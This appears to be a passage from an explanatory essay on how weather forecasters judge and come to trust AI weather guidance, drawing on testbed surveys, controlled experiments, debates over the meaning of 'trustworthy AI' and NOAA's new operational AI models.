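The other mistaken expectation was that AI is free of bias. SF15, one of the most enthusiastic forecasters, liked AI because it could give answers "absent of human bias". But people choose the training data and often label it, as they did for the storm-mode tool. Observations can be biased too. For example, hail is more likely to be reported where people are around to see it.

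The hope that AI can correct bias is more realistic. In forecasting, bias often means a systematic error, such as a model that is regularly too warm in one valley. An AI program can learn from past forecasts and observations to correct that error, but it may still reproduce other errors in those data.

SF15 was enthusiastic about AI partly because of a misunderstanding, while CF09 had worked with the technology and had doubts. Two forecasters are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why openness to AI is not a good measure of how well someone will use it.

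### The testbed survey

Researchers had noticed that operational forecasters seemed hesitant to adopt machine learning, and often attributed this to the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its answers. David Harrison, McGovern and colleagues examined this explanation in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, using a survey at the Hazardous Weather Testbed's 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment. They asked participants how important various factors were in deciding whether a product would be useful, and compared the answers for machine-learning and traditional products.

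The experiment ran online from 3 May to 4 June because of the pandemic. McGovern puts attendance at 133 forecasters, researchers and students, not all of whom necessarily answered the survey. Some joined from as far away as Britain and Australia. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2021* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2021) describes the experimental products, several of which were based on machine learning. Some of these gave the probability of hazards such as hail, while others predicted storm mode or estimated whether a report of wind damage came from a gust of at least 50 knots. The survey therefore reached people while they were comparing products like these with other guidance.

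Participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance. This fits the interviews, in which many forecasters cared more about performance than technique, and CF10 compared AI with the National Blend of Models. It suggests that some of the hesitancy about AI is ordinary caution about new guidance. The authors also stress that people need to be able to explain how a product behaves and that users need thorough training, so the finding does not mean that forecasters are happy with opaque products.

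Differences between groups of people were larger. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreed about which factors matter most for a new product's success in operations, so researchers who rely on their own priorities may build something that forecasters do not need. In the 2024 testbed study of global AI models, for example, recommendations from others mattered more to researchers and developers than to forecasters.

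The survey's respondents were testbed participants, who are probably more interested in experimental tools than the average forecaster. They also rated how important factors were in general, which may differ from what they rely on during a busy shift.

### Developing tools together

Harrison and colleagues proposed a new process in *Leveraging Co-Production to Bridge Research and Operations in Operational Meteorology* (2025), using other answers from the same survey about the importance of collaboration at each stage of development. In co-production, developers and users work on a product as equal partners.

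Existing procedures assume that a product moves steadily from research to operations, so returning to an earlier stage can look like failure. The proposed process expects developers to go back. McGovern outlines how it works:

1. In the initiating phase, developers learn how forecasters work, for example by shadowing a shift. Forecasters explain what the product must do and what they would like it to do if possible.
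2. In the design phase, the two groups agree on goals and a rough plan, giving priority to what the product must do.
3. In the production phase, developers build a mock-up, prototype or working system and keep forecasters informed.

The team then evaluates the result and addresses any poor performance or new needs in the next version. Ideally, one or two forecasters would sponsor a project and give regular feedback throughout.

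Co-production isn't always the best choice. Security rules or limited access to data can make it difficult, and a project that challenges normal practice may do better to start with a prototype, because forecasters might otherwise reject an unfamiliar idea before they have anything to try.

In *Machine Learning Co-Production in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison (2022) applied the approach with forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center to develop two products. One predicts lightning hazards, and the other imitates the county-based watches for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes, updating them as the expected threat moves. The two products are useful examples of the process, but they aren't enough to establish how much the collaboration improved the result.

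### Users other than forecasters

Transport officials, emergency managers and oil and gas companies also use AI guidance to manage weather risks, and AI2ES includes them among its expert users. However, the findings in its slides come only from forecasters. The team has also proposed asking people who write and review US climate assessments how they judge AI models.

*Publications/Open Access Work* (Sutter, 2025) lists a tool developed with the New York State Department of Transportation that classifies road surface conditions from roadside camera images and weather forecasts. Wirz and Cains co-wrote the technical paper. People labelled the training images by hand, and the project published data from a content analysis of the labelling. Content analysis is a social-science method for getting several people to classify material consistently and checking how far they agree. It addresses the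 inconsistency that worried some forecasters about the storm-mode labels. In October 2025, Sutter, Wirz and colleagues were still preparing a paper on how they developed the tool with its users.

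## Perceived trustworthiness and actual performance

The interviews recorded forecasters' perceptions of how trustworthy a tool was, and the AI2ES team uses "trustworthiness" to mean this perception. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) defend this usage in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* with a review of research on trust between people, trust in automation, and trust and risk.

### The argument for calling trustworthiness a perception

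The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust is a relation between a person and a thing. Nobody trusts a hail tool in the abstract. A particular forecaster trusts it for a particular purpose.
2. In practice, trustworthiness is "perceptual". Users decide for themselves whether, when and how far to trust a model's output, even if its developers followed every standard for trustworthy AI.
3. It is also "context-dependent". The same forecaster may judge the same tool differently when time is short or the stakes are high.
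4. Developers control the model, but they don't control the user's assessment or the situation. Trustworthiness therefore "cannot be completely guaranteed nor built entirely into an AI system".

The word "entirely" allows for a large contribution from developers. NSF NCAR states the view more bluntly on its website, calling trustworthiness "not a property of the AI itself".

Most of the argument is hard to dispute, but its conclusion depends on the second step, which is partly a choice of words. Someone who thinks "trustworthy" means "deserving trust" can accept everything Wirz and colleagues observe about users and still say that developers sometimes build a trustworthy tool that forecasters misjudge. The role of context doesn't settle whether trustworthiness depends on perception, because actual performance can depend on context too. A hail tool might do well on the Great Plains and badly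 in the mountains, whatever anyone thinks of it.

The team chose these terms because it disliked how others used them. In her slides, McGovern complains that policy documents and AI research use "trustworthy AI" inconsistently and stress performance without discussing it precisely. In practice, this means attending to users and their circumstances as well as to the model.

### Trust, confidence and how to measure them

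Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues (2024) found similar problems with the word "trust" in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. Researchers have proposed dozens of varieties of trust in machines, and they disagree about whether trust differs from confidence, credibility or reliance. The paper grew out of an online workshop in August 2022 attended by 30 social, psychological, geophysical and computer scientists.

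One model from risk research defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because they seem to share your intentions or values. It defines confidence as a belief, based on experience or evidence, that things will happen as expected. By these definitions, forecasters who want to see a tool's verification are mostly talking about confidence. Siegrist, one of the model's developers, concludes that "trust" is the wrong word for relying on modern technology. But studies find that trust and confidence are strongly associated, so the two may be hard to separate in practice.

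Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can trust a type of guidance because it is often skilful, yet have little confidence in what it predicts today. A single rating from 0 to 10, like the one in the severe-weather interviews, can't separate trust in the guidance from confidence in a particular prediction.

Trust also changes with experience. The limited research on AI embedded in other systems suggests that trust falls sharply after errors and recovers slowly, and a rating from one afternoon would not show this. Bostrom and colleagues want studies that follow professionals over time, and better tests of whether measures of trust and reliance measure what they are meant to. They warn that testbeds and laboratory experiments can leave out much of the pressure and competing information of a real forecast office.

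Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can say how much trust a model deserves. Some call trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's trustworthiness, as defined by some standard. Others reply that trust is partly emotional, so its appropriateness cannot be judged by performance standards alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat the question as unresolved.

Warranted trust is reliance that matches how well the guidance performs at the task. A forecaster can get this wrong by relying on a poor tool or by ignoring a good one.

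### A poor model that people like

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists treat trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing that people trust, and "perceived trustworthiness" as a separate idea. Defining trustworthiness as a perception has an odd result. A bad hail tool with attractive maps is trustworthy until forecasters discover its errors, and then it stops being trustworthy although the tool hasn't changed.

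Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, make the same distinction and try to explain how people get from a system's actual trustworthiness to the trustworthiness they perceive. They borrow from the psychology of judging personality. We can't see extraversion directly, so we infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Users likewise judge an AI system from cues, and their judgments are accurate when relevant cues are available and users notice and interpret them correctly.

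The proposed model still needs testing, but it fits the interviews well. The hail tool's agreement with the Storm Prediction Center was easy to see but only weakly relevant, because the developers had tuned the tool to match. Verification statistics were relevant and available, but the two forecasters who couldn't interpret them gained little.

Schlicker and colleagues add that one person's assessment becomes a cue for the next. If a respected lead forecaster praises a tool, the rest of the office may adopt that opinion whether or not it is right. They also cite experiments in which people trusted poor systems or underrated good ones, so the example of the bad hail tool is realistic.

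### Can a model be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers reject both usages because they think only people can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual argument. To be trustworthy, something must have the right motives or goodwill, or honour moral obligations to the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so it is a mistake to call them either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

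Zanotti and colleagues argue that trust in AI is related to trust between people but distinct from it. They want the term to cover the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system, because it is hard to distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one by performance alone.

Metzinger's objection has little effect on the forecaster studies. AI2ES defines trust in terms of reliance under uncertainty, and a forecaster who relies on a hail probability doesn't assume it has good intentions. Anyone who accepts the objection could replace "trust" with "reliance" in most of the findings with little change in meaning. Goodwill does matter when forecasters depend on a tool's developers to be honest about its failures.

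### What the AI2ES team can reply

The team's definition already contains the best reply to the example of the bad hail tool. The team defines trustworthiness as an assessment of whether and how far someone *should* trust a thing, and such an assessment can be wrong. The team can therefore say that forecasters perceive the bad hail tool as trustworthy and are mistaken. It can add that it needs to study perceptions because forecasters act on what they believe about a tool's performance. NSF NCAR likewise wants users to have "good reason" to trust a system, as well as the right conditions.

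I think this reply succeeds, but it concedes that there is something for the assessment to be right or wrong about.

Schlicker and colleagues call that actual trustworthiness, and most people would call it trustworthiness. The remaining disagreement is largely about the word, but it affects what people choose to measure. An institute that tracked only forecasters' ratings would count it as progress if a more persuasive slide deck raised those ratings, even if the guidance had not improved.

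### A good record and a rare event

Even a careful forecaster can end up with unwarranted trust. Suppose an AI temperature model is typically off by 1.5°C on ordinary days and 8°C on days of record heat, which make up 1 per cent of all days. An older physical model is off by 2°C on ordinary days and 3°C on record days. Over 1,000 days, the AI model's average error is about 1.6°C and the physical model's about 2.0°C.

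If record days fall independently, a forecaster who compares the two models every day for two months has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing none. Heat records tend to cluster, so the actual chance is higher. A forecaster who sees no record day will reasonably prefer the AI model and then rely on it in a heatwave, when it performs much worse than the other model.

Those numbers are invented, but some models do have this weakness. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares AI models with HRES, a physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on record-breaking events. Misses contribute most to the AI models' error scores, while false alarms contribute most to those of HRES. For one type of record, the global results imply that the AI model Pangu-Weather caught about 96 of every 1,000 record-breaking events, missed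 the rest, and forecast about 83 others that never happened.

The models differ mainly in calibration, and less in how well they distinguish record events from other weather. A forecaster who knows that a model's forecasts are too low in extreme conditions could therefore, in principle, correct some of the error.

Newer AI models may not share the problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes are better than physical models at predicting record-breaking heat. A newer model may deserve trust that its predecessor didn't, so forecasters can't safely apply their opinion of one AI model to another.

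### Better forecasts without more confidence

Few studies have measured forecasters' opinions and their forecasts together. Flora, Gallo and colleagues did so at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in May and early June 2022 for *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (2024). Their machine-learning tool uses output from the warn-on-forecast system to estimate the chance that a given storm will produce a tornado, large hail or damaging wind.

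Each day the organisers ran two groups in separate online meetings. Both could use the warn-on-forecast system, but only one was supposed to use the machine-learning guidance. Each group had two NWS forecasters and four to six other participants, assigned at random, and people typically spent part of the week in each group. Participants drew maps of the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods that afternoon.

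The NWS forecasters with the guidance made better maps. On a measure of how well they caught events without raising false alarms, they scored 20 to 25 per cent higher for hail and wind. The gain for tornadoes was over 50 per cent, but there were too few tornadoes for that figure to be very reliable. Participants rated the maps the next day and also gave significantly higher marks to those that NWS forecasters had drawn with the guidance.

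On 3 May, for example, the guidance highlighted northwest Ohio, where the raw warn-on-forecast output showed only a weak signal for wind. Forecasters who had the guidance included the area in their maps, and damaging winds followed.

Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their own forecasts. Most people with the guidance said it had helped their confidence, but their comments suggest that it made them more confident when it agreed with their expectations and less confident when it didn't. That is a sensible reaction, and it makes confidence in a forecast a poor measure of how much a tool has improved it.

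Before participants knew how the forecasts had turned out, they rated the guidance most useful for wind and least useful for tornadoes. Flora and colleagues judge that its actual benefit followed the same order. With only three hazards, this is slight evidence, but it suggests that forecasters can sense, after very little practice, where a tool is useful.

People who had the guidance reported looking at more products, perhaps to check guidance that surprised them, even though the researchers had expected it to save work by summarizing many other products. This extra checking may partly explain why they performed better.

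The tool also included explanation graphics. Participants could click on a storm to see how five of its characteristics compared with those of past storms that had produced severe weather. Some felt this helped them understand what the model was doing, others found it one more thing to read, and many barely used it. A short trial may understate the value of a new display, but on a busy shift an explanation has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to read.

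Both groups in the experiment used the same website, and only reminders and the honour system kept the control group away from the guidance. The volunteers were probably keener on new tools than most forecasters, and Flora and colleagues acknowledge that some may have trusted the guidance too much. Despite these weaknesses, random assignment makes the experiment much stronger evidence about a tool's value than ratings alone.

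### The 2024 trial of global AI models

In a trial at the 2024 testbed, Maria Madsen and colleagues compared how well global AI models perform with how well people think they perform. More than 160 forecasters and researchers took part in the testbed, according to *The 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed Spring Forecasting Experiment*. Madsen, McGovern and one other member of the team belong to AI2ES, so the trial is not wholly independent of the institute.

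Participants compared seven-day forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2 with those of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's physics-based global model. All four models started from the same GFS estimate of the atmosphere. Participants looked at winds, pressure patterns and temperature around areas of severe weather and judged the forecasts against a later GFS estimate of what had happened.

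In the results McGovern presented, the GFS had the highest average rating. GraphCast's rating was slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two models rated significantly lower. Participants chose the GFS as the best model on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on 4. Forecasters and non-forecasters agreed on the best model overall and on the best AI model. Both groups gave similar weight to most factors in their trust and the least to knowing the developers.

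Participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures. Madsen and colleagues think this is probably because its maps contain more realistic detail. AI models often produce smoother maps, and the usual scores favour smoothness, as *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) points out. If a model predicts a sharp storm 200 km from where it occurs, the scores penalise it twice, once for predicting a storm where there was none and once for missing the real one. They penalise a model less if it predicts a weak storm spread over the whole area.

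So the participants weren't necessarily wrong. Seven days ahead, much of the fine detail in a GFS map will be in the wrong place, and anyone who takes it literally is trusting the model too much. But a forecaster may learn more about the type of weather to expect from a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place than from a blurred one. Whether the participants were wrong depends on the task, which supports what Wirz and colleagues argue about context. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure that suits the task before they can accuse forecasters of misplaced trust.

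A follow-up at the 2025 testbed hid the models' names so that reputation could not directly affect the ratings. Participants assessed five AI models alongside the GFS and ECMWF's physical model. They also compared two versions of GraphCast and found that it placed large-scale weather features better when it started from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere than from the GFS's (NOAA, 2025). Opinions of GraphCast therefore partly reflect the data it starts from.

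Meteorologists have rated newer storm-scale models favourably. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), testbed meteorologists gave forecasts from an AI model called StormScope a median score of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations. They clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, another AI model, which imitates the warn-on-forecast system. AI models were rated again in spring 2026, according to OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* (2026), which announces the company's own result. All these ratings are of forecast quality and don't show how far anyone would rely on the models when issuing a warning.

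### AI guidance in operations

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2 date from 2022 and 2023, and the 2024 participants thought such models still needed work before operational use. In December 2025, NOAA introduced three AI-based global systems of its own, which WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) describes:

- **AIGFS** produces a single forecast in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly two and a half hours for NOAA's physical global models. NOAA says it beats the traditional GFS on many large-scale features.
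- **AIGEFS** produces an ensemble, a set of 31 forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. It is about as skilful as the physical ensemble and needs 9 per cent of the computing resources.
- **HGEFS** combines the 31 AI forecasts with 31 physical ones, and NOAA says it outperforms either set alone on most major measures.

Jacob Carley, who helped lead the work at the NWS, told WVTF that the AI models are too coarse to capture the effects of mountains. He suggested that forecasters might rely on AIGFS for the track of a large winter storm, and on finer physical models and their own knowledge for the local effects.

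The National Hurricane Center, the part of the National Weather Service (NWS) that forecasts tropical storms, has gone through something like the three phases that Cains and colleagues describe. In the NWS's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the Center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about the new models and building trust in them. Staff and outside partners tested the models before forecasters used any for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, forecasters began to consult the models, which came from Google DeepMind, NOAA and ECMWF, alongside other guidance.

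Hogsett cites Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025 as a Category 5 storm, as a success for the AI models. They identified its likely track and intensity very early. Hogsett warns against judging a model by one storm and says traditional models did better in other cases. The Center's official forecast, which people put together from all the guidance, was still more skilful than any single model over many storms.

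Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that a wider evaluation of Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, on Atlantic and western Pacific storms from 2020 to 2025 found important physical limitations.

*AICON* reports that German forecasters who compared the two models daily thought the AI model's rain forecasts were as good as the physical model's, but noticed that the AI model tended to underestimate extremes. Daily comparison can evidently reveal this kind of weakness if it lasts long enough to include some extreme weather.

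NWS forecasters can see tornado probabilities in real time from a machine-learning tool called TORP, and the University of Oklahoma (2025) says these have influenced warning decisions. The guidance that Flora and colleagues tested is due to become operational with the warn-on-forecast system, Flora writes in *Predicting thunderstorm hazards with WoFS and machine learning*.

This evidence shows that forecasters use AI guidance, but there appears to be no published measurement of how much they rely on it. Comparing official hurricane tracks with AI tracks would not be enough to measure this, since the two may agree because both are right or because the physical models predicted a similar track. A better test would record forecasters' predictions before and after they see the AI guidance, then check whether they moved towards it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.
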